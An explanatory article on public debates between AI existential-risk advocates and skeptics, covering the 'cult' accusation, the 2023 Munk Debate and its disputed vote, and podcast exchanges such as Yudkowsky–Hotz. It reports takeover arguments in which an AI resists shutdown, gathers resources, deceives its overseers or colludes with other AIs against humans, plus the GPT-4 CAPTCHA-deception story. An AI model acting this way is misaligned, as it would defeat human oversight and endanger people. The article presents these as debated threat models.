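# Public debates between AI risk advocates and skeptics, and whether they show open-mindedness

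## Why would debating critics answer the charge of being a cult?

Since the late 2000s, people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity have publicly debated people who disagree. Some of these exchanges were staged debates, which were timed contests on a fixed motion, usually with an audience vote before and after. Others were long podcast conversations or exchanges of blog posts. AI risk advocates argue in public that existential risk from AI deserves urgent action. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. AI risk skeptics think this risk is negligible, unsupported or overstated, whatever they think of AI's other harms. Many of the best-known advocates come from two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community formed around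 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays on how to reason well. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. Critics have called these movements, and their shared worry about AI, a cult.

### The doom thesis and those who doubt it

The doom thesis is the claim that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction if companies keep developing it as they do now. The usual argument starts from the companies' aim of building systems that outdo people at nearly every mental task, including designing better AI. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully check which goals result. Whatever its goal, a capable system has some reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, since it cannot pursue the goal while it is off. If it is also far more capable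 than the people trying to stop it, they will fail. The system need not be malicious or even conscious for this to happen. *Why AI may not save the world*, a forum reply to one prominent skeptic, places the danger in goals that are unrelated to human ones.

Advocates mean this literally, though they differ over how likely it is and call each person's estimate their p(doom). In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

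Skeptics reject the thesis for different reasons, and a reply that satisfies one can fail to address another's objection at all. Some think that superhuman AI is far off, or that talk of it is salesmanship. For example, the rocket and AI company SpaceX told investors that the industry was on the verge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match or surpass people in all areas. Maréchal (2026) calls that typical Silicon Valley hype in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. This kind of skepticism depends on a forecast, so each stronger model gives some reason to doubt it.

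Others expect very capable machines and think that people will control them. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued this in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the firm's website. He says that animals have goals because evolution primed them to fight for survival, and that software, which has no such history, will no more come alive and want to kill us than a toaster will. According to the forum reply, nobody can rule out goals in a machine, because nobody knows what happens inside today's language models. The doom thesis also requires only a machine that steers toward outcomes, as a chess program steers toward checkmate, whether or not it is alive. Andreessen could answer that people still own the computer the chess program runs on. The crux (the point that would change either side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about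 it) is then whether owning a machine is enough to control it once it can outthink its owners.

A third kind of skeptic agrees that AI does harm but sees extinction as a distraction from the harm it does now, such as discriminatory hiring and non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Several American states had passed laws against these harms by June 2025, when a federal bill threatened to stop states from enforcing their AI rules for ten years (Struyk, *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*). Andreessen nonetheless counts these skeptics as a newer branch of "doomers", even though they are skeptical about extinction.

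Finally, some regard the alarm as a cover for regulation that benefits particular businesses. Andreessen compares the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers because it made them rich. He argues that sincere believers are again providing cover while incumbent firms get protection from competitors. This suspicion returned strongly after Coxon resigned. Ough describes how a researcher named Parker Thayer traced the early spread of Coxon's posts to the accounts of known doomers, and their network's funding to Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two wealthy donors who also invest in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company himself, called the affair a "psy op". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, conceded that well-funded groups do promote the warning, but replied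 that industry insiders were promoting the psyop story for motives of their own. Thayer's findings, if they hold up, are evidence that the warning's promoters are organised and funded, not evidence about whether the warning is true. Andreessen himself accepts that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments must also be considered on the merits.

### Who has made the cult charge, and in what words

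The cult charge is the accusation that AI risk advocates form a closed group insulated from outside criticism. Its best-known source is an essay Andreessen published on the a16z site on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described it that day as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen wrote that AI risk "has developed into a cult" that had drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors. He compared it to Californian groups such as the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, both of which ended in mass death.

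Andreessen's main argument for the label is a comparison with millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will soon transform society and that a devoted few will bring it about or survive it. He quotes Wikipedia's definition and inserts AI terms in brackets, matching the transformation to the arrival of AI and the dramatic events to airstrikes on data centers. But that definition covers what people believe, not whether they listen to critics. He comes closer to accusing advocates of insulation when he explains why they sound so extreme. He says they have no secret knowledge but have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", which implies that their confidence comes from one another.

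David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, spoke of a "doomer cult" on 10 June 2025 at an Amazon conference in Washington. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. As Struyk reported the remarks, Sacks meant people who favor restrictive regulation, underrate economic growth and overestimate job losses. The report does not mention extinction. By November 2025 Sacks was speaking of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, summed up as an alleged billion-dollar plot to turn the public against AI. In September 2026 he had left the White House but, according to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, still advised the president and co-chaired his science council. That month, in an interview for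 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he spoke of "panic", which is a different accusation because a panic spreads through the public at large rather than staying within a closed group.

Two essays from the middle of that September apply the word "cult" more broadly still. Despite its title, *The cult of AI armageddon* (Stock, 2026) describes effective altruists as a "loose society" whose members think themselves uniquely able to avert disaster and whose ethics permits the occasional lie for the greater good. Stock's complaint is more about dishonesty than closed-mindedness. Maréchal asks why anyone would bet the economy on "cult-like beliefs", by which she means the belief in AGI itself. The investors racing to build AGI share that belief with the people who fear it, so her usage might well include Andreessen.

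### What a debate could answer

*How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, a post by an effective altruist who stayed anonymous to keep their name from being linked to the accusation, reports finding no established academic definition of a cult or checklist for identifying one. The post's own attempt begins with "a closed group".

The cult charge counts against a belief because it implies that the believers are closed to outside argument. Oddness alone doesn't discredit a belief, since many odd beliefs have turned out to be true. Agreement among many intelligent people is normally some evidence for a belief, but only if they could have heard the other side and changed their minds. If they hear only one another and blame every objection on the critic's bad motives, they would agree just as firmly if they were wrong, so an outsider can disregard their agreement. Someone who accepts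 the cult charge therefore doesn't have to judge the doom thesis itself.

Arguing with critics in public therefore looks like a rebuttal. If a group survives by keeping criticism out, one would expect it to avoid able critics, or at least to avoid them in front of its own members. Advocates who debate a leading skeptic and let anyone watch the recording are doing what such a group would be expected to avoid.

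Debating critics rebuts only one version of the charge. Andreessen remarks that cult members are "engaging at dinner parties and on TV", so a good public performance would not have changed his mind. It would not answer Stock either, since a person who is willing to lie for the greater good may also debate very well. Anyone who agrees with Thayer that the alarm is a funded campaign will see a debate as part of that campaign.

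### What Yudkowsky wrote about cults

Yudkowsky addressed the accusation more than fifteen years before Andreessen made it, without pointing to debates. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from a press report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning their critics. Yudkowsky saw no need to look for a hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopedia, because he thought any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep working against the drift, just as a house warms up when the air conditioner stops. He argued that having a true idea does not protect a group. Devotion to reason does not either, and his example was the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who had made rationality their rallying cry. He therefore wanted people to ask how cultish a group is and in which parts of its activity. In science, for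 instance, they can ask whether journals favor famous names and how well blind review works.

One reader of the post suggested that a group that publicly identifies with rationality has at least accepted a public standard critics can hold it to. Another answered that such a group can redefine rationality until the critic's methods no longer count. A third wondered whether one could ever tell the sound of a group cooling its own cultishness from "a fake recording of such". These readers weren't discussing staged debates, but the same worry applies fully to those debates.

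On 30 December 2007, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Cultish Countercultishness*, on the site Read the Sequences. He observed that checklists of cult traits include items that fit political parties and corporations just as well, such as teaching members to distrust outside criticism "as having hidden motives". That item also fits much of the quarrel of September 2026, on both sides. He wrote that when people argue over whether a group is a cult, the accuser treats one trait that fits as proof, while the defender treats one that doesn't fit as a refutation. He imagined a nervous member who reads that cults deprive people of sleep and is relieved because his own group lets him sleep.

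"We debate our critics, so we are not a cult" has exactly this form. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning it proves very little.

Yudkowsky also declined to reassure anybody. He pointed out that a real guru would gladly give an elaborate argument that his group was no cult, so such an argument from him shouldn't change the listener's mind. "It's a wrong question", he wrote, and told people to look at how the group reasons and decide for themselves. He admitted to worrying that Singularitarianism, the movement then forming around the prospect of superhuman AI, might eventually become a cult. He also noticed that people asked him about cults much more often when he talked about powerful AI than when he talked about probability theory, and he suspected that the strangeness of the belief bothered them, rather than any fault in the reasoning.

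This advice is convenient for the founder of a movement, who can call the question wrong and not have to answer it. Most outsiders also cannot spend months watching how a group reasons. Public debate still has a modest use under this advice. In an hour or two, an outsider can watch an advocate respond to objections from a competent critic and judge the reasoning directly instead of inferring its quality from a label.

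No prominent advocate seems to have offered debates as proof that the movement is open. The nearest thing is a remark in Asterisk, a magazine close to the same circles. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* credits Yudkowsky with spending time with people who disagree with him and discouraging social isolation, but that concerns his personal habits, not his public debates. The article also finds that people who come to the community through his essays often want a cult because they are looking for an authority to trust, and a leader's tolerance of dissent does not change that. Treating the debates as an answer to the cult charge is an observer's inference, and the advocates had other reasons to take part, including a larger audience.

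### Main exchanges

- November–December 2008: Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky
- 22 June 2023 (Munk Debate): Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell
- August 2023: Connor Leahy and George Hotz
- August 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky and George Hotz
- July 2024: Liron Shapira and Robin Hanson
- November 2024: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram
- September 2026 (declined): Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

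## What happened at the Munk Debate on AI in 2023?

The best-known staged debate about the doom thesis took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, sixteen days after Andreessen published his essay. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine learning researcher at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Bengio and LeCun, though on opposite sides, had both helped to create the technology and had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks.

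The Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charity, has run the Munk Debates since 2008, usually twice a year, on subjects from foreign aid to political correctness. Rudyard Griffiths, who co-founded the series, moderated the AI debate. He interviewed all four speakers beforehand, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcripts. The debate sold out Roy Thomson Hall, a concert hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

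The debate does not test the cult charge well, because neither advocate came from Yudkowsky's circle. Tegmark was closer to it than Bengio. He was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* describes him as a supporter of effective altruism. Bengio had been interested in AI safety for about a decade, but he told Griffiths that he had thought through the danger only in the last few months, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. His example is better evidence that warnings about AI could persuade an outsider than that insiders listen to their critics.

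Griffiths had hosted a smaller version of the argument before. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) records that Mitchell debated the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021. The motion called the quest for "true AI" one of the great existential risks of our time. Russell argued that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that nobody knows how to write down everything people value in a single objective. Mitchell answered that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple errand would lack human common sense, so it shouldn't be called superhumanly intelligent.

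*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post by an independent researcher, traces much of this dispute to the meaning of "intelligent". Russell called a machine intelligent if it could steer the future flexibly toward many different goals, while Mitchell's use of the word included something like helpfulness. They could both be right about the word, and it would still be unclear whether a machine with Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's would be dangerous. The author thought they should have debated that question instead. Mitchell made the same argument in Toronto two years later.

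Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. They then held an open discussion for about 40 minutes and gave short closing statements.

### The case for the motion

Tegmark told Griffiths that it had always seemed obvious to him that people could lose control of machines much smarter than themselves, and that he was surprised by how little anyone did about it. He described three ways it could end badly. First, an AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't quite match ours and kill people as a by-product, much as people wiped out species by cutting down rainforests for money. Second, an AI might perfectly obey an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. Third, even if no machine is faulty and no one wants to kill, companies that hand jobs and then management to AI could outcompete those that don't. Armies and governments would face the same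 pressure, and eventually people would be neither in control nor economically useful. Tegmark thought this last danger was the most obvious and the least discussed.

On stage, Tegmark added an argument about scale, outlined in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording. He argued that the damage a technology can do has grown exponentially, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons. LeCun had written that engineers would make AI safe by refining it step by step. Tegmark replied that this may work for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence, presumably because people might not survive the first bad mistake. This answers LeCun directly, but it assumes that the dangerous machine arrives before its builders have learned enough from smaller accidents. In MLST's *Munk debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David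 Foster objected that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism for extinction.

Bengio relied less on particular scenarios. He argued that the brain is a machine, so science gives no reason to think that computers cannot match it. Computers would also have an advantage because they can share what each has learned. He didn't consider GPT-4 dangerous in itself. He said it had something like human intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning, which researchers might take a few years or a few decades to add.

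After that he saw two problems. If powerful AI is easy to obtain, someone will almost certainly misuse it. And whatever its goal, a machine has reason to keep itself running, which also gives it reason to control its surroundings and to please or fool the people in them. Bengio said he would worry even if all this were 20 years away. He pointed to climate change, on which governments have done little for decades.

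### Two different cases against it

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He thought nobody could yet say how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had built it, just as nobody could have said in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He expected human-level AI to arrive gradually. Engineers would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved properly and only then build a smarter one. If they couldn't make it safe, they wouldn't build it. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Baboons and chimpanzees have that wish because they evolved in hierarchies, he said, and orangutans lack it because they did not. He expected good people, who far outnumber criminals and terrorists, to have better AI than them.

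LeCun nevertheless called autoregressive large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe". These models produce text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on those before it. He said they would remain unsafe even if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, which he doubted would happen. He proposed "objective-driven" AI instead, which would act only to meet objectives and safety constraints that its designers build in, perhaps including something like empathy. He admitted that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." This is the weakest point in his case, because he based his confidence on a design that nobody had tested.

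Mitchell saw no sign of the problem, so she did not need a solution. She told Griffiths that current systems "don't want anything". In her view, they learn from text and lack the understanding that people gain by living in a body and acting on the world, but we imagine that they have minds because they use our language. Her example was a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to that person. She looked into the story and found that a human experimenter had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in, and that the model could not access the web.

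In the debate, she recalled that people had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s. She repeated her point from 2021 that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they meant by a request. The only scenario she found plausible was deliberate misuse, and she trusted society's many layers of institutions and technology to protect it from such a sudden shock. She also thought the warning itself did harm by drawing attention away from disinformation and bias, and compared it to calls for halting vaccines based on unfounded speculation.

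The two skeptics disagreed about most of their reasons for opposing the motion. LeCun expected engineers to build machines smarter than people and thought constraints designed into them would keep them safe. Mitchell did not expect such machines in the foreseeable future, and she thought real intelligence would include enough common sense to make at least some of those constraints unnecessary. Opponents of a motion need only one good argument, but nobody could consistently accept both of these. If LeCun was right about where AI was heading, Mitchell's main reassurance, that such machines were not coming soon, failed, and only his untested design was left.

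Karl von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), speculated that the split helped the skeptics by making LeCun look like the moderate on stage. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, wrote in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, and that their remaining disagreement was between optimism and pessimism, with no solid evidence to settle it.

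### What would have counted as a threat?

Much of the debate was about which side had the burden of proof. Tegmark asked the skeptics for evidence that AI was not a threat, and Mitchell replied that there was no scientific evidence that it was. Bengio said that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, a variant of a stock example of an unfalsifiable claim, but that researchers had plenty of evidence that machines were becoming more capable. He also said that anyone who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. This was a good reply to LeCun, whose case amounted to a forecast that engineers would solve the problem. A listener could believe that forecast and still vote for the motion, reasoning that engineers work hardest on dangers they take seriously.

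Griffiths read out a definition of existential risk that included the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so it covered Tegmark's worry about people handing over their decisions to AI. The skeptics pointed out that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their abilities. The advocates answered that earlier machines had replaced physical work and left people with mental work, but a superhuman machine would replace both.

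The speakers never agreed on how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a threat. Tegmark put the chance above 10%, by von Wendt's account, while LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. In the last closing statement, Tegmark told the audience that a vote for the motion required only a chance above zero, not certainty. By that standard, even the skeptics should have voted for it, since they called the risk negligible but did not insist that it was zero. The motion named no threshold, so two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably have voted on opposite sides.

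One question from the interviews bears more directly on open-mindedness. Griffiths asked each speaker which argument from the other side deserved the most credence. LeCun named the difficulty of designing AI for safety and Mitchell named misuse, though each explained why it did not worry them much. Neither advocate named a skeptical argument. Tegmark said that the growing number of prominent people who acknowledged the risk gave him hope, and Bengio talked about regulation, which Griffiths had suggested to him as a possible answer.

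### The vote

At a Munk Debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains support wins, even if most people still disagree with it. In the first vote, held by phone, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said they might change their minds, which Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The second vote failed because the voting application stopped working. Griffiths asked for a show of hands and seems to have seen no clear majority. Von Wendt later counted the hands visible in the video behind the stage and found almost a tie. Griffiths declared a provisional draw and promised everyone who had bought a ticket a ballot by email within 24 hours. The organisers published two different results:

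| Ballot | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Phone vote before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| Vote after the debate, first figure | 61% | 39% |
| Vote after the debate, final figure | 64% | 36% |

LeCun and Mitchell won the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the swing toward them as 3 points, whereas Global Nerdy reported 4. Rounding could explain the difference. For instance, if support for the motion fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the drop of 3.8 points would round to 4, but the rounded shares, 67% and 64%, would differ by 3.

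A more serious confusion appeared on 28 June, when Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The 3 percent is the net swing, which does not measure how many people changed their minds. If 20 voters in every 100 had switched to opposing the motion and 17 had switched to supporting it, the swing would still be 3 points, although 37 people had changed sides. The small swing therefore does not contradict the 92% who said they were open to persuasion, but it is equally consistent with few people having changed their minds.

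Chance alone could also have produced a swing of this size. Suppose that each ballot were an independent random sample of *n* people. The 95% margin of error on the change would then be

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/*n* + 0.64 × 0.36/*n*).

Von Wendt noted that the number of people who answered the email was unknown. With 1,000 replies to each ballot, the margin of error for the change between ballots would be about 4 points, more than the reported swing. With 2,500, it would be about 2.6 points, slightly less than the swing.

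But neither ballot was a random sample, and the larger problem is that supporters and opponents of the motion may have replied at different rates. If nobody in the hall changed their mind, but 50% of supporters and 57% of opponents returned the ballot, the result would be 64 to 36, the same as the final figure. Reply rates of 50% and 65% would produce the first figure of 61 to 39. Differences of that size are plausible, since people who have just heard that their side might win an upset may be keener to vote. Opponents could also have replied at a lower rate than supporters, which would have hidden a larger swing to the skeptics. More replies shrink the margin of error but don't remove this bias unless nearly everyone replies. The email went to people who had bought tickets, so anyone who came on a friend's ticket may never have received a ballot.

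Across the 33 Munk Debates with a listed swing between 2008 and November 2026, the median swing is 6 points, and 14 debates had swings of 3 points or less. The side opposing the motion won 20 of the 31 that had a winner. In the AI debate, that side also had twice as many people to win over as the advocates did, which is an advantage because the side that gains votes wins. The series had also had trouble with a vote count before. After Steve Bannon debated David Frum on populism in 2018, the organisers announced that Bannon had swayed the audience, but the next day they blamed a technical error and reported no net change.

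The vote is therefore no evidence that the advocates won many people over, and only weak evidence that they lost any. Both sides can still quote a favourable summary of it. The organisers' page lists a win for the skeptics, while The Hub's headline, which Munk Debates reprinted, was that the crowd considered AI an existential threat although "a few were persuaded otherwise".

Even when such a ballot works, it misses voters' reasons and any change in their views that doesn't change their vote. Gans, for example, was firmly against the motion before and after the debate, but LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems, at least the short-term ones. His reasons for voting against the motion had not come up on stage. He doubted that a superintelligent machine would fight people over the Earth when the rest of the universe holds far more resources. He also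 thought such a machine would hesitate to build a smarter successor, because it would face the same problem of control that people face with AI.

### What the speakers did next

Two days after the debate, Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long list of questions and answers. He wrote that he wanted to clarify the arguments for himself because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and he had said something similar on stage. In another essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he asked how rational colleagues with shared values could disagree so strongly, and called for more humility. Whatever he hoped to learn in Toronto, his purpose there had been more practical, to get something done about the risk. When Griffiths asked whether humanity would act to reduce the danger, he answered, "I have to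 try my best, and that's why I'm having this debate."

Bengio also seems to have joined the discussion under von Wendt's post on LessWrong, a rationalist community forum. Von Wendt had listed Bengio's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. A commenter writing as Bengio explained that the figure concerned the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. Von Wendt then corrected the table.

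In the same thread, readers responded to von Wendt's statement that he would have been among the 8% of the audience who were unwilling to change their minds. One reader called this stance "deeply flawed and corrosive", and von Wendt explained that he had only meant that he expected to hear nothing new. Another reader, who had sided with the skeptics but moved toward Bengio during the debate, said that the post made the forum look like an "echo chamber". After being downvoted, this reader offered to continue in private, but von Wendt replied that downvotes were only a signal and encouraged them to keep posting openly. Dissenters evidently risked downvotes on the forum, but its members also criticised one of their own for sounding closed-minded.

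At the debate, LeCun bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. The bet runs until June 2028 and is going badly. As of December 2026, the leading public systems are still LLMs, and developers have trained them to reason at length and carry out long programming tasks. LeCun has kept to his position. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his later view that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably through designs other than LLMs.

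Bengio's guess that deliberate reasoning might be only a few years away has held up well. His range for superhuman AI, which von Wendt gives as 5 to 20 years, does not begin until 2028. Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years or even one, and used this to argue that there was no time to lose. No machine surpassed people at everything in those two years, though he had presented the forecast as other people's.

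Mitchell's prediction that AI would not soon replace people in every part of their lives still stands, but her description of the technology is now out of date. In 2023 she could point out that GPT-4 had depended on a person to type in each step and had no access to the web. Current models browse the web, write and run programs, and work for hours without anyone guiding each step, so those limits are no longer a reason for reassurance.

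## What happened when advocates and skeptics argued on podcasts?

The Munk Debate left four speakers about 40 minutes for open discussion. On podcasts, two people have often argued for two hours or more, with no vote at the end. That leaves time to find out what would change a guest's mind. The format also gives more influence to the host, who chooses the guests and may belong to one side.

### Pinker and Russell on one goal or many

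Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) is the transcript of a podcast episode from 15 June 2020. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has written popular books on language and human progress. The host, Lucas Perry, worked for the institute, which Tegmark co-founded, so he was on Russell's side. But he said little once Pinker and Russell began to disagree. The discussion of existential risk lasted about 42 minutes.

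Pinker and Russell started with much in common. Pinker agreed that a system's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants, which advocates call the orthogonality thesis and he credited to the philosopher David Hume. He thought this counted against the doom thesis, and he attributed people's wish to dominate to evolution, as LeCun and Andreessen later did. He also denied that a machine must protect itself to reach its goal, since a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The bee shows that an agent can give up its life for a goal, but Russell needed only the weaker claim that a machine can achieve most goals better if it keeps running.

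Pinker mainly criticized a scenario in which a machine harms people as a side effect. In a common example, the machine turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. In an example from Russell's book, it looks for a cure for cancer by giving people tumors. Pinker called these stories self-refuting. He argued that no sensible engineer would give a powerful machine a single goal, since even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, and that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else wouldn't be intelligent.

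Russell avoided a quarrel over the word "intelligent" by talking about a "superoptimizer", a system that is extremely good at reaching whatever objective people give it. Pinker conceded that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace. The dispute then narrowed to whether giving it more goals would remove the danger.

Russell said they would not, because any list of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and the list will always leave something out. Suppose a machine divides a fixed amount of a resource between the things on its list and something people value that nobody listed. If every extra unit spent on the listed things raises the machine's score, its best plan leaves nothing for the unlisted one, however long the list is. Russell's example was the color of the sky, which nobody would think to list, though many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange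 with pink stripes.

Pinker replied that "the scare stories all involve systems that are given a single goal". That was true of the stories but didn't answer the argument, which Russell had to repeat. Pinker then said that engineers should test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell challenged him to write down the correct objective and doubted that testing would catch a wrong one. He pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip extensively and still missed a bug in its arithmetic. He said that to test a machine more capable than people, engineers would have to simulate its effects on the whole world.

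A few minutes later Pinker gave a better answer, which was that engineers could build tools for specific problems and never build a machine that ranks whole futures and may use any means to reach the best one. He added that if people are too unpredictable for engineers to foresee every failure, a machine couldn't outwit them every time either. Russell granted that a machine could not foresee a person's life a century in advance, but thought it could do global damage without such foresight.

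By then both men opposed building a general-purpose superoptimizer. Their central disagreement, though neither identified it, was whether AI developers would avoid building one without being warned. Russell's best evidence came in his closing statement, too late for Pinker to respond. LeCun had once told him that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. When Russell asked about Facebook's use of clicks to decide what people saw, LeCun said the company had dropped that because it was the wrong objective. The story supports both sides, since Facebook deployed a bad objective on a global scale but its engineers noticed and replaced it. Pinker's confidence depends on future mistakes being as easy to reverse.

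Each man made a concession. Pinker said he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and restrict it. Their shared view of deep learning, the method behind today's LLMs, has held up worst. Both thought it would stall unless researchers revived older ideas, and Pinker said it had already stalled in some ways. His evidence was that digital assistants could not handle a request for music players without a camera, which current models handle easily.

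### Yudkowsky's arguments with Hotz and Wolfram

On 15 August 2023, Yudkowsky argued for 90 minutes with George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai. The moderator, Dwarkesh Patel, leaned toward the skeptics. He mentioned "the main reasons I still think doom is unlikely" in the notes to an earlier four-hour interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. This time he promised to stay mostly out of the way, according to Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), an automatic summary of the recording.

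Hotz had prepared to argue that AI could not improve itself into a superintelligence almost overnight. Yudkowsky disagreed but said the speed didn't matter much, because a large enough gap between AI and human ability would be fatal even if it opened slowly. They therefore spent much of the debate on a point that would not have changed Yudkowsky's conclusion. Hotz conceded that people would be "in trouble" if they faced minds billions of times smarter than humanity.

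Late in the debate, they found a sharper disagreement about whether superintelligent machines would cooperate with one another. Yudkowsky expected the machines to reach an agreement that excluded humans, while Hotz expected them to fight. The two men used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

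Hotz wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), posted under his online name, that he was delighted to have reached "an empirical point of disagreement". He was 99% sure that two complex real-world systems could not solve this problem under time limits. He knew that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown that certain programs can cooperate if they can read each other's source code, but he thought nobody would hand their source code to an opponent. Some commenters on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate*, a LessWrong post, also argued that a machine can't be sure the code it receives is the code the other machine runs. Another commenter came away agreeing with Hotz and changed their forecast for AGI from 1–3 years away to nearly 10.

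Even if Hotz was right that the machines would not cooperate, they could still kill everyone while fighting one another over resources, and Patel asked why their failure to cooperate should save us. Hotz's reassurance came mostly from his belief that the change would be slow. He estimated in his post that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is a billion trillion operations a second) and all human brains had 160,000. The machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up, which would take 64 years at his rate of one doubling every four years. That estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. One LessWrong commenter thought his figure for the brain was 10 to 100 times too high, and a hundredfold error would cut the wait to about 39 years. If computing power doubled every year, the machines would catch up in 16 years even with his brain figure.

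In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Miessler (2023) enjoyed the exchange but complained that such debates "fail to isolate the disagreements". He wanted the speakers to find one disagreement, then settle it or drop it before moving to the next.

This problem persisted in a longer conversation between Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), released on 11 November, lasts four hours and 18 minutes. Tim Scarfe of that show had criticised Tegmark's case after the Munk Debate, so Yudkowsky was not among allies. Wolfram kept returning to computational irreducibility, his idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. He also wanted to settle what it means for a machine to "want" something. Yudkowsky thought the matter was too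 urgent for that. He objects even to the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quoted him as saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk".

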